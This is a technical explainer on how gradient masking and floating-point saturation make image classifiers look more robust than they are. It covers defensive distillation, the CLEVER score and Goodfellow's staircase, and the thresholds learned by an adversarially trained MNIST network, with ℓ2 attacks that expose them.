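(p − 1) × (gradient of the true logit) + q × (gradient of the rival logit)

In exact arithmetic, p − 1 equals −q, which gives the formula from the ballot example. A large z therefore shrinks the loss gradient without changing its direction.

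Computers usually store these values as 32-bit numbers with 24 binary digits of precision. Near 1, such numbers are about 2⁻²⁴ (6 × 10⁻⁸) apart, so p rounds to 1 when e^(−z) is smaller than this, which happens near z = 24 × ln 2 ≈ 17. The numbers are much more finely spaced near zero, and the smallest positive one is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The rival's probability q therefore does not underflow to zero until z is near 149 × ln 2 ≈ 103.

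When the margin is between 17 and 103, the first term of the gradient is zero, which leaves only the gradient of the rival's logit multiplied by a tiny number. FGSM uses only the sign of each component, so the small size doesn't matter, but the signs can now be wrong. For example, if the true logit has gradient (3, 1) and the rival logit has gradient (1, 2), the margin's gradient is (2, −1). FGSM should therefore lower the first input and raise the second, which would reduce the margin by 3ε. With the first term missing, it raises both inputs and the margin increases by ε.

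If the rival's logit is constant, as class B's was in the worked network, the second term is zero anyway. The computed gradient would then be zero once z reaches about 17, even on a steep piece.

Above z = 103 both terms are zero for any pair of logits, and neither FGSM nor PGD changes the input. The gradient can vanish at a smaller z because some hardware and software replace every number below 2⁻¹²⁶ with zero, so q becomes zero from about z = 87. This may be why the ballot mark with a margin of about 98 had a computed gradient of zero.

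Dividing the logits by 100 reduces a gap of 98 to 0.98. The rival's probability is then 0.27, and neither term of the gradient rounds to zero. As with the ballots, following the margin instead of the cross-entropy also works, because the margin's gradient contains neither p nor q.

### The same fault in defensive distillation

An earlier defence had failed in the same way. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reasoned that large gradients make adversarial examples easy to find, and designed a training method to reduce them. Their method, defensive distillation, has four steps:

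1. Train a network whose softmax first divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature.
2. Record the probabilities that this network gives to each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, on those probabilities in place of the true labels.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network.

They tested it with an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels, up to 112 input values, to make the network output a chosen class. At T = 100 the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that FGSM's success rate on MNIST also fell, from 88.03% to under 1.5%.

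After distillation at T = 100, the mean size of the gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 without distillation. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence that the network had become less sensitive to its input. But they computed in 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot represent numbers as small as 10⁻⁴⁰ at full precision.

Their theoretical argument was that the gradient of the softmax output contains a factor of 1/T, so for fixed logits a higher temperature gives a smaller gradient. They expected the weights to preserve this effect after T returned to 1, but acknowledged that this needed further analysis. But training changes the logits. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured the ℓ1 norm of the logits and found an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at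 T = 100. The distilled network had learned much larger logits, which largely cancelled the division by T. When T returns to 1, these large logits are no longer divided, so the softmax saturates.

Carlini and Wagner restored the division inside the attack and made two smaller changes. The modified attack made the distilled network assign the chosen class to 96.4% of images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an undistilled network. They warned that this comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

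Later that year, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, dropped the softmax altogether. For a target class t, their attack minimises

max(largest other logit − logit of t, 0)

together with the size of the change. It succeeded on every image they tried, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and in each of three ways of measuring the change. For randomly chosen targets, the average ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example was 1.76 on the ordinary MNIST network and 2.2 on the distilled one. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.33 and 0.60. So distillation may have moved the decision boundary somewhat, but by much less than the original success rates suggested. On MNIST, the distance also had no relation to the temperature (a correlation of −0.05), although the older attack succeeded less and less often as the temperature rose.

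Adversarial examples built on an ordinary network, without using the distilled network's gradients, also fooled the distilled network. This confirmed that it misclassified inputs close to the originals. The success rate reached 100% when the ordinary network misclassified the examples with enough confidence, though the confidence setting had to be about twice as high as for an undistilled target.

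Rounding does not explain every failed attack on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM still failed after they divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why. Perhaps the loss curves too much over FGSM's single large step. An attack on the logits can also fail because of its own design. One version of the pixel-changing attack gives all logits equal weight, so it rejects a pixel that raises the target class's logit by 10 if it also raises the least likely class's logit by 15.

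*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original method, discusses it as a case of gradient masking, and proposes a variant.

### Choosing a loss that survives rounding

The margin loss removes the exponentials, but its gradient still scales with the logits. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) notes that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask this gradient too. The paper's loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying every logit by the same positive number does not change it. Ballots have only two classes, and therefore no third logit, so Mahmood and colleagues used a modified version.

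In 2023, Yu and Xu proposed a different approach, a loss called MIFPE ("minimise the impact of floating-point errors"). It keeps the cross-entropy but first divides the logits by the current gap between the top two, so the rescaled gap is always 1. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, point out that 1 was an empirical choice and derive a better value. They bound the gradient's relative error by the largest possible rounding error divided by the gradient's size, and pick the rescaled gap t that makes the gradient largest. Their loss, T-MIFPE, recalculates t from the logits at every step.

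With two classes the calculation is short. If Δ is the original gap, the attack multiplies the logits by t/Δ, and the loss gradient has a size proportional to

t / (1 + e^t)

This is largest at t ≈ 1.28, where it equals 0.278, only about 3.5% more than the 0.269 given by the old value, t = 1. Without rescaling, a gap of 98 gives about 10⁻⁴¹.

The experiments also show that rescaling can make a large difference, though the exact scale matters little. Yu and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps with each loss. On a CIFAR-10 defence called neural level sets, at a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 79.12% with cross-entropy, 40.07% with the margin loss, 45.10% with DLR, 40.15% with MIFPE and 40.12% with T-MIFPE. The plain margin loss, by then nine years old, did as well as the new T-MIFPE loss.

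Most defences in their comparison do not have this problem to the same degree. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks at that budget, switching from cross-entropy to T-MIFPE lowered robust accuracy by 0.64 to 3.19 percentage points. Yu and colleagues describe floating-point error as a root cause of overestimated robustness. There must be others, because a network trained by a method called MMA kept 47.05% accuracy under T-MIFPE but only 39.76% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

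Defences that mainly resist the cross-entropy gradient keep appearing. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) used an attack that rescales the logits to find a subtle case, which it traced to a training method that reweights the cross-entropy. In *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026), a method that masks parts of the input during training strongly resisted PGD with the cross-entropy loss but had almost no accuracy left against the same kind of attack with the DLR loss. Adding a penalty on the logits restored much of the lost robustness but somewhat reduced robustness to the cross-entropy attacks.

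### Small loss gradients without any defence

A network can have tiny loss gradients without special training. On ordinary networks, Carlini and Wagner found that a loss built on the softmax output had an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports tests of a normally trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer ReLU network, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Ten steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255 reduced its accuracy to 0.25%, or about 25 images. The loss gradient had an average ℓ1 norm of 0.030 on those images and 3,021 on all the others. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 0.00%.

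The 25 images would be safe according to the first-order estimate. With a gradient of 0.030, a change within the budget should raise the loss by less than 0.01 on average, whereas a misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because its true class has at most half the probability. Yet the AutoAttack result implies that essentially all of these images had an adversarial example within the budget. PGD seems to have missed these examples because the gradients were uninformative.

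This conclusion is inferred from averages. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues do not trace individual images, and their figures cannot show whether the softmax had saturated or the logits were flat. They cite the same columns as evidence that small gradients accompany robustness. Comparing 0.030 with 3,021 also exaggerates the difference, because the second group includes the nearly 24% of images that the network misclassified before any attack, for which no confident correct answer suppresses the loss gradient.

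For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the same table, smaller gradients mostly coincide with robustness. PGD failed on 39.98% of the images, and the average gradient norm was 11.78 on those images and 86.82 on the rest. AutoAttack, which is stronger, failed on 34.96%, so about seven in eight of the images that withstood PGD also withstood AutoAttack.

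## The CLEVER score: estimating a safe radius from sampled gradients

The gradient at one input can mislead. One remedy is to take gradients at many points around the input, as Weng and colleagues do in their CLEVER score (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). The score uses the ball bound, min(m/G(R), R), where G(R), the steepest slope in the ball, is estimated from random samples.

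### Computing the score

For an input x and one rival class, the original experiments used the following steps, with R = 5:

1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly at random from the ball around x.
2. At each point, compute the gradient of the margin and take its dual norm.
3. Keep the largest of the 1,024 norms.
4. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and read off its upper end-point, a.
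6. Report m/a or R, whichever is smaller.

For an attacker who will accept any wrong class, the score is the smallest value over all rivals.

Step 5 is there because the largest sampled gradient usually falls short of the true maximum, so dividing by it would overstate the safe radius. Extreme value theory offers a correction. If the maximum of more and more independent samples settles into a limiting distribution (after suitable rescaling), that distribution must belong to one of three families. Gradient norms in the ball have an upper limit, so Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family, which also has one. The probability that a maximum is at most y is

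exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a

and 1 from a upwards. Here b sets the spread, c sets the shape, and a is the largest possible value, which serves as the estimate of G(R).

Strictly, the theory does not cover ReLU networks, because the gradient norm is constant within each linear region. With enough samples, every batch would include the steepest region and all the maxima would be equal, leaving no curve to fit. In practice there are so many regions that the maxima vary. They passed a standard goodness-of-fit test for the reverse Weibull curve on at least 93% of images for every network, and on nearly all images for most networks. But the test only checks the sampled maxima, so it cannot reveal a steeper region that no sample hit.

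CLEVER is still much better than a single gradient. In the two-input network, the first-order estimate at (0.4, 0.5) was infinite. With R = 0.08, about 7% of CLEVER's samples land on the steep piece, where the slope is 40. Every batch almost certainly includes some of them, so the score is 1/40 = 0.025, safely below the true distance of 0.075.

In the 100-input version, each sample has at most a 3.3 in a billion chance of landing on the steep piece, so the chance that at least one of the 512,000 samples lands there is at most 0.17%. If they all miss, every gradient is zero and the score equals the cap, 0.08, although the class changes at 0.0505. A larger ball would avoid this overestimate. With R = 0.5, about 4% of samples land on the steep piece, and the score drops to 0.0005. The score can therefore be too high or far too cautious, depending on R.

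### Scores above known adversarial distances

The distance to an adversarial example is an upper limit on the safe radius, so any score above that distance is wrong as a lower bound. Weng and colleagues checked the scores this way using Carlini and Wagner's attack. On two ImageNet networks, MobileNet and ResNet-50, the ℓ2 score was too high for at most 4% of images. On a third, Inception-v3, it was too high for 15% to 25%, depending on the target class, though usually by a fairly small amount.

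Some of the smaller networks had larger errors. On a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score was 0.599 and the attack's average distance was 0.262 when the target was the runner-up class. On an MNIST network whose ReLUs had an upper cap, the average score was 3.312 and the average distance was 2.349 when the target was the least likely class. A capped ReLU is flat above its cap as well as below zero, which may have made steep pieces harder to sample. The scores for this network also kept changing as Weng and colleagues added samples.

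CLEVER uses the logits instead of the softmax output, so it avoids the mistake that made defensive distillation look so strong. Distillation raised the average ℓ2 CLEVER score on MNIST only from 0.721 to 0.865.

### Goodfellow's staircase

Ian Goodfellow, the lead author of the FGSM paper, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, puts a staircase in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network g. The staircase replaces each pixel value t with

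h(t) = ceil(ct)/c

where ceil rounds up to the next whole number. With c = 255, this rounds each pixel up to a multiple of 1/255, the step size of an 8-bit image. An 8-bit image passes through unchanged, so any 8-bit adversarial example for g also fools the combined network. But the staircase is flat everywhere except at its jumps, and a random point has zero probability of landing exactly on a jump. All the sampled gradients are therefore zero, and the score takes its highest possible value, R.

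The ball bound requires a Lipschitz function, and a function with jumps is not Lipschitz. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp. A ramp that starts at s, has width w and rises by 1/c is a scaled difference of two ReLUs:

(1/(cw)) · [max(0, t − s) − max(0, t − s − w)]

The output rises with slope 1/(cw) from s to s + w, and the second unit then cancels any further rise.

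One pixel needs 255 ramps, or 510 ReLUs, so a 784-pixel digit image needs 399,840 ReLUs. Adding them as a layer in front of a ReLU network gives another ReLU network. This network is Lipschitz, so the theorem behind CLEVER applies to it.

### How narrow the ramps must be

Let φ be the fraction of each step that the ramp takes up. The ramp's slope is then 1/φ. Goodfellow's illustration has φ = 1/5, so a single pixel sits on a flat part 80% of the time. For the gradient to be zero whatever g is, all 784 pixels must be on flat parts at once. If the samples spread evenly over the steps, the probability of this is

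0.8^784 ≈ 10⁻⁷⁶

A typical sample has about 157 pixels on ramps, where the staircase multiplies the gradient by 5. Only these pixels, a fifth of the total, keep a nonzero gradient, so the average ℓ1 norm is about the same as without the staircase, while the ℓ2 norm is about √5 ≈ 2.2 times larger. Ramps of this width would therefore leave the ℓ∞ score roughly unchanged and lower the ℓ2 score.

The samples would still underestimate the Lipschitz constant. The slope is steepest where all 784 pixels are on ramps, at five times the slope of g, but a sample lands there with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸. If all the entries of g's gradient are the same size, the steepest of 512,000 samples has about 210 pixels on ramps, and the ℓ1 norm of its gradient is only 1.3 times that of g's gradient. The underestimate does little harm because the ramps are so short that g still determines how the output changes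 over longer distances.

To hide the gradient completely, the ramps must be much narrower. With n pixels and N samples, the probability that every pixel of every sample is on a flat part is

(1 − φ)^(nN) ≈ e^(−φnN)

For this to be 99% with n = 784 and N = 512,000, φ must be about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹, which makes the ramps' slope about 40 billion. CLEVER would then give an ℓ2 radius of 5. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled a convolutional MNIST network without the staircase at an average distance of 1.5. The exact ball bound would also be uninformative, because its radius would be close to zero.

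These ramps would be 10⁻¹³ wide in pixel values, so the construction needs 64-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, subtracting 10⁻¹³ from most pixel values changes nothing, so the two ReLUs of a ramp cancel and the step disappears.

Goodfellow's argument is therefore correct in the limit of very narrow ramps, but on a digit image CLEVER would detect the ramps in the illustration. The 100-input network is a more realistic counterexample, with an output weight of only 20. As inputs are added, CLEVER becomes more likely to detect a staircase, since one pixel on a ramp is enough, but more likely to miss a unit that switches on only when many inputs rise together.

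### The reply

Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied that October in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They pointed out that CLEVER avoids saturation by using logits, and that its many random samples will probably include some outside any small region with masked gradients. For staircases and similar transformations, they borrowed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Since h(x) is close to x, they treated h as the identity when computing the gradient, and recorded the gradient of g at h(x).

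They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two transformations, one that reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 and one that applied JPEG compression. With random target classes, the average ℓ2 score was 0.356 without a transformation, 0.262 with 3-bit colour and 0.278 with JPEG. Neither transformation inflated the score, and they concluded that their results resolved Goodfellow's concerns.

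This answers the objection only for masking that the evaluator knows about. Goodfellow had accepted that a user who knew about the staircase could remove it. If the staircase is written as ReLUs, nothing marks it as a special transformation, and backpropagation runs without an error and correctly returns zero. To remove it, the evaluator would have to recognise that this layer hardly changes its input, and the 100-input network has no such layer. Using logits avoids saturation only in the softmax, whereas Goodfellow's example was saturated sigmoid units inside the network.

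The reply also introduced a second-order score for smooth networks. Let b be the dual norm of the gradient at x, and let a now be the largest norm of the matrix of second derivatives in the ball. The safe radius is

(−b + √(b² + 2am)) / a

again capped at R. If the gradient at x is zero, this gives √(2m/a) instead of infinity. It does not help with ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero inside every linear region. Sampling them would give a = 0, and as a approaches zero the formula becomes m/b, the first-order estimate.

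### Proving a bound on the slope

An evaluator who has the weights can prove an upper bound on G(R) without sampling. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduces a method for this called Fast-Lip. It first bounds each hidden unit's input over the whole ball and uses these bounds to sort the units into always on, always off and uncertain. Then, for each entry of the gradient, it assumes the worst combination of uncertain units. The norm of these worst-case entries is at least G(R).

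In the 100-input network, the unit cannot switch on within a ball of radius 0.05, so the slope is provably zero throughout the ball and the guaranteed radius is 0.05. The class changes at 0.0505, so this guarantee is almost exact, whereas CLEVER's estimate of 0.08 is too high.

On trained networks the proven radii are often much smaller than the estimates. These are average ℓ∞ radii for 100 MNIST images with random target classes:

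| Network | Proven (Fast-Lip) | Estimated (CLEVER) | Exact | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 units | 0.027 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| 3 layers of 20 units | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.025 | 0.071 | not feasible | 0.129 |
| 3 layers of 1,024 units | 0.012 | 0.072 | not feasible | 0.148 |

On the two small networks, CLEVER's average is below the exact distance and closer to it than the proven radius is. This makes it a useful estimate for comparing ordinary networks, but the score for a particular image could still exceed that image's exact distance.

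### Sampled estimates today

CLEVER remains in use. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a widely available software library, includes it as a standard metric, and *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) still uses it as a comparison. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) calls it a "reliable and well-established measure" of local robustness. Some users take far fewer samples than the original experiments did. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) takes 100 per input, which leaves a 37% chance that every sample misses a steep piece filling 1% of the ball.

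Papers on Lipschitz constants are more cautious. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* describes CLEVER as scalable and often tight, but says it provides no formal certificates. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) treats sampled gradient norms as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, but a safe radius needs an upper bound because the constant is in the denominator of the radius formula. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) argues that one cannot estimate an upper bound for a function known only through samples unless the samples cover every point.

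*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) reports a motion-planning test that used a Lipschitz bound almost 32 times too small. The samples did not contradict the bound, and the planner certified a path as safe even though it hit an obstacle.

*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) measured CLEVER's errors by using interval arithmetic to enclose the true maximum slope. On small networks with one input, CLEVER's estimate of that slope was on average about 1% too low. In one case the estimate was about 127 when the true value was 2.45. No sampled gradient can exceed the true maximum, so this error probably came from the fitted curve. It would have made the estimated safe radius too small.

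Methods designed to prove bounds can also fail if their code ignores rounding error. In a tiny ball around a point where two creases cross, the true Lipschitz constant was 0.323 and CLEVER's estimate was 0.282. Three proof-based methods, including Fast-Lip, returned 0.041.

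## The adversarially trained digit classifier that learned thresholds

Sometimes the flat pieces of a ReLU network are wide enough to protect it. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier on PGD examples and found that it had learned to ignore small changes to black pixels. This made the network very robust in the ℓ∞ norm. It also made the network look robust in the ℓ2 norm, until later attacks showed that it was little better there than an ordinary network.

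### Training on the worst case

Mądry and colleagues describe robust training as two nested problems. An attacker looks for the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most, and training looks for the weights that keep this worst-case loss low:

minimise, over the weights, the average of max L(x + δ)

where the maximum is over all δ within the budget. At each training step, PGD alters a batch of images and the optimiser updates the weights on the altered images. Researchers call this adversarial training. Danskin's theorem supports it: the gradient of a maximum, with respect to the weights, is the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. The theorem needs a loss that varies smoothly with the weights, which is not quite true of ReLU networks, but in practice the training loss fell steadily. It also needs PGD to have found the maximum. If PGD misses the worst change, the update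 lowers the loss somewhere else.

The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a layer of 1,024 units. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image. During training, PGD took 40 steps of 0.01 and could change each pixel by at most 0.3 (the ℓ∞ limit), on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. After normal training, FGSM reduced the accuracy of this design from 99.2% to 6.4%. After adversarial training, accuracy was 98.8% on clean images, 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under the strongest attack, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

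### Three filters out of 32

The network was small enough to inspect by eye. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of the three had a single nonzero weight. A filter normally combines neighbouring pixels, but one with a single weight only rescales the image. After the constant and the ReLU, its output for a pixel of value x is

max(0, αx − β)

which stays at zero until x exceeds β/α. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give approximate values for a network that Mądry's group had released as a public challenge. Two filters have a threshold of 0.3, with slopes of 0.6 and 1.34, and one has a threshold of 0.7, with a slope of 0.86.

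Most MNIST pixels are either black or white. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3, a black pixel can rise only to 0.3, which is the lower threshold. All three filters still output zero, so they pass no change to the later layers. The other 29 filters have very small weights, so changing a black pixel still has a slight effect through them. Apart from that effect, the protection follows from arithmetic and does not depend on evidence from failed attacks.

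White pixels are less simple, because lowering one from 1 to 0.7 changes the output of all three filters. But a later layer could cancel that change. The difference

max(0, x − 0.3) − max(0, x − 0.7)

is 0 for every x up to 0.3 and 0.4 for every x from 0.7 upwards. It is a ramp like those in Goodfellow's staircase, except that here the flat parts are as wide as the budget. A network that combined its filters in exactly this way would compute the same result for a purely black and white image after any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.3. Real MNIST digits also have grey pixels along their edges, where the filters do have a slope, and these pixels may account for many of the errors that PGD still found.

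Thresholds alone did not make the network robust. It also had sparse weights in its second layer and very uneven biases in its output layer, which may have made it require stronger evidence for some digits than for others. Mądry and colleagues tried to build these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

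Experiments also suggest that the ℓ∞ robustness is real. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network of the same design and attacked it with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. PGD left its accuracy at 91.1%. Boundary Attack++, which uses only the predicted class and not gradients, left it at 98.5%. If the gradients had kept PGD from finding many errors, Boundary Attack++ should have lowered accuracy more than PGD did.

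### Four pixels are enough

The ℓ∞ norm limits how far each pixel moves but lets all of them move at once. The ℓ2 norm limits the total and lets an attacker concentrate it on a few pixels. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 has an ℓ2 length of

√(784 × 0.3²) = 28 × 0.3 = 8.4

while turning four black pixels white has an ℓ2 length of √4 = 2. Turning four pixels white is therefore less than a quarter as long, yet it takes each of them far past both thresholds.

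A black pixel is 0.3 from the crease where a threshold filter switches on. Only that pixel has to change, so the distance is the same in ℓ∞ and ℓ2. An attack limited to 0.3 in ℓ∞ can therefore go no further than the crease, but one limited to 2.0 in ℓ2 can go well beyond it.

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 2.0 must decide how to divide it. If n black pixels each rise by 2/√n, the total amount by which they pass 0.3 is

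n(2/√n − 0.3) = 2√n − 0.3n

The total increase that passes the threshold is 2.8 when the attacker raises four pixels equally, peaks at about 3.3 for 11 pixels, and is almost zero for 44. Spreading the budget over all 784 pixels raises each by only 0.07, which is too little to switch on any filter. A successful attack therefore has to raise a few background pixels by a large amount.

The gradient does not help with that choice because the slope of max(0, x − 0.3) is zero at a black pixel. Only the other 29 filters contribute to the gradient over the black background, and their contribution is weak. PGD in the ℓ2 norm moves a fixed distance along the gradient, so it mainly changes the pixels in and around the digit's strokes, where filters are already on.

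Random starts help a little. A point drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius 2 in 784 dimensions typically moves each pixel by about 0.07, so a rise of 0.3 in a given pixel is 4.2 standard deviations. With 784 pixels, roughly one start in a hundred moves some pixel past the lower threshold, usually barely. Ten thousand restarts would include about a hundred such starts, each of which gives PGD information about one more pixel.

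Mądry and colleagues had tested the network with ℓ2 PGD, an attack that follows gradients, and reported quite good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5, which is enough to turn 20 black pixels white. They remarked that changes of this size could confuse a person. Stronger attacks did not confirm the reported accuracy.

### Working back from the other class

An attacker can avoid the flat piece around x by starting somewhere else. The linear-region attack of Croce and colleagues starts at a point that the network already assigns to another class and works back towards x. This version of the attack uses the ℓ2 norm:

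1. Choose a rival class and find the training image nearest to x that the network correctly assigns to it. For MNIST, the attack did this for each of the five highest-scoring rivals.
2. Bisect the straight line between x and that image to find a point just across the decision boundary.
3. Work out the linear region that contains this point. Within it, solve for the smallest change to x that gives another class a score at least as high as the original class's.
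4. If this change is smaller than the best one so far, keep it.
5. Pick a random point close to the current best adversarial example. If its on/off pattern is new, repeat from step 3 in its region, and otherwise pick again.
6. Stop after 500 regions for each starting image.

Step 3 is the same kind of quadratic programme as in Croce and Hein's attack. It has one condition for the scores, one for the state of each hidden unit and two for each pixel, to keep its value between 0 and 1. As it runs, the solver produces a lower bound on the size of the smallest change in the region. Once that bound exceeds the size of the smallest change found so far, the solver moves on, because the region cannot contain a smaller one.

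In the two-input network, suppose the attack on x = (0.4, 0.5) starts from the class-B point (0.9, 0.5). Bisection stops at (0.55, 0.5), which is 0.15 from x. In that region the first unit is on and the second is off, so the margin is 21 − 20(x₁ + x₂), which is zero where x₁ + x₂ = 1.05. The nearest point to x on that line is (0.475, 0.575), at an ℓ2 distance of 0.106. The attack finds this exact answer without using the gradient at x.

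In their earlier version, Croce and Hein found it impractical to move from one region to its immediate neighbours, because the solution usually lies where many creases meet, and the number of regions that meet there grows roughly exponentially. Random sampling avoids listing them. The newer version samples close to the current best point (on MNIST, half of the steps are shorter than 1.6% of that point's distance from x) and directs 80% of the steps towards x. It also runs about a thousand times faster, which allowed Croce and colleagues to attack networks with up to 2.9 million units.

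The attack is called gradient-free, but the linear formula in each region is made of gradients, which the software computes by ordinary backpropagation. Instead of climbing the loss from x, the attack uses gradients at points where the relevant filters are already on.

### What the attack found

Croce and colleagues ran the attack on the released challenge network, the same one whose thresholds Tramèr and Boneh list. For comparison they used PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool. DeepFool treats the network as linear at the current point, moves to where the linear version would change class, and repeats. These are the robust accuracies on 500 MNIST test images at an ℓ2 budget of 2.0:

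| Attack | Normal training | Trained on ℓ2 PGD | Trained on ℓ∞ PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 1.8% | 79.0% | 91.8% |
| PGD, one start | 10.6% | 69.8% | 81.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| PGD, 10,000 restarts | 2.8% | 67.2% | 53.6% |
| Linear-region attack | 0.2% | 68.0% | 3.2% |

The linear-region attack shows that, in ℓ2, the ℓ∞-trained network is almost as vulnerable as the normally trained one, although it looks the most robust of the three when tested with DeepFool or with PGD from one start. DeepFool did worst on this network, as one might expect of an attack that relies on the first-order estimate at each point.

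The gap between attacks depends on the perturbation budget. At a budget of 1.5, the linear-region attack reduced accuracy to 25.8%, compared with 35% in an earlier evaluation that took the best of 11 attacks for each image. At 3.0, it reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with 6.4% for PGD with 10,000 restarts and 46.8% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Using many restarts therefore does work if the budget is large enough.

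MNIST networks trained to be provably robust in the ℓ∞ norm showed a similar pattern. At an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, one of them kept 27.0% accuracy under PGD with 10,000 restarts but 4.8% under the linear-region attack. The proofs covered only small ℓ∞ changes, so these results do not contradict them.

On most other networks the attack had little or no advantage. On the ℓ2-trained MNIST network at a budget of 2.5, it reduced accuracy to 41.6%, while PGD with 10,000 restarts reduced it to 36.6%. On three CIFAR-10 networks, each tested at five budgets, it beat the best of the other attacks only once, by 0.4 percentage points, and trailed by up to 1.4. On two much larger CIFAR-10 networks, it and PGD were never more than 3 points apart. Its largest lead on traffic-sign networks was 4.2 points.

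It is also slow. For 500 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics processor, it took 150 hours, compared with 55 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, 18 for PGD with 10,000 restarts at a single budget, and less than a minute for DeepFool. The extra time is hard to justify where gradients are informative. The attack is useful because it was never more than 5 points behind the best of the others, while each of the others overestimated robust accuracy by at least 50 points in at least one case.

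### The same errors without the weights

An attacker can find these errors without the weights. The Boundary Attack, which Tramèr and Boneh used for the ℓ2 norm, starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original while staying misclassified, using only the predicted class. At an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, their ℓ∞-trained network had 78.1% accuracy under PGD and 14.0% under the Boundary Attack.

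Earlier researchers had noticed such gaps but disagreed about the cause. Some said the network was overfitted to the ℓ∞ norm, which Tramèr and Boneh consider unfair because the network does exactly what it was trained to do. Others said adversarial training makes gradients smaller. Tramèr and Boneh object that this would not explain why gradient attacks work so well on the same network in the ℓ∞ norm. Thresholds explain both the gaps and the success of those ℓ∞ attacks. Within the ℓ∞ budget, the important filters almost never switch, so the loss is smooth and PGD can follow it. An ℓ2 attack has to switch some of them on, and the loss then changes in steps. When Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss for two images, the successful change was at right angles to the direction PGD had taken.

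### Training against several norms at once

If a network trained on ℓ∞ adversarial examples is weak against ℓ2 ones, an obvious remedy is to train on both. Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks on ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, ℓ2 changes of up to 2 and ℓ1 changes of up to 10. An ℓ1 limit favours large changes to a few pixels even more than an ℓ2 limit does. For each image, one network, "max", trained on whichever of the three attacks raised the loss most, and another, "avg", trained on all three.

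All the training attacks followed gradients over many steps. These are the accuracies at the ℓ2 budget of 2:

| Training | PGD | Boundary Attack | Worst of all ℓ2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| ℓ2 only | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| "avg" | 77.7% | 64.6% | 58.3% |
| "max" | 75.7% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

Both combined networks learned thresholds to resist the ℓ∞ attacks, and these thresholds prevented the gradient attacks used in training from finding ℓ2 and ℓ1 errors. When an attacker could choose any of the three norms, the "avg" network kept 49.9% accuracy and the "max" network kept 52.4%.

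Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points its attack finds. It can do this by moving the decision boundary away from the data or by making the attack fail, and the training loss does not distinguish between the two. Researchers already knew that training against a single gradient step can lead to masking. This experiment showed that training against a strong attack with many steps can lead to it too.

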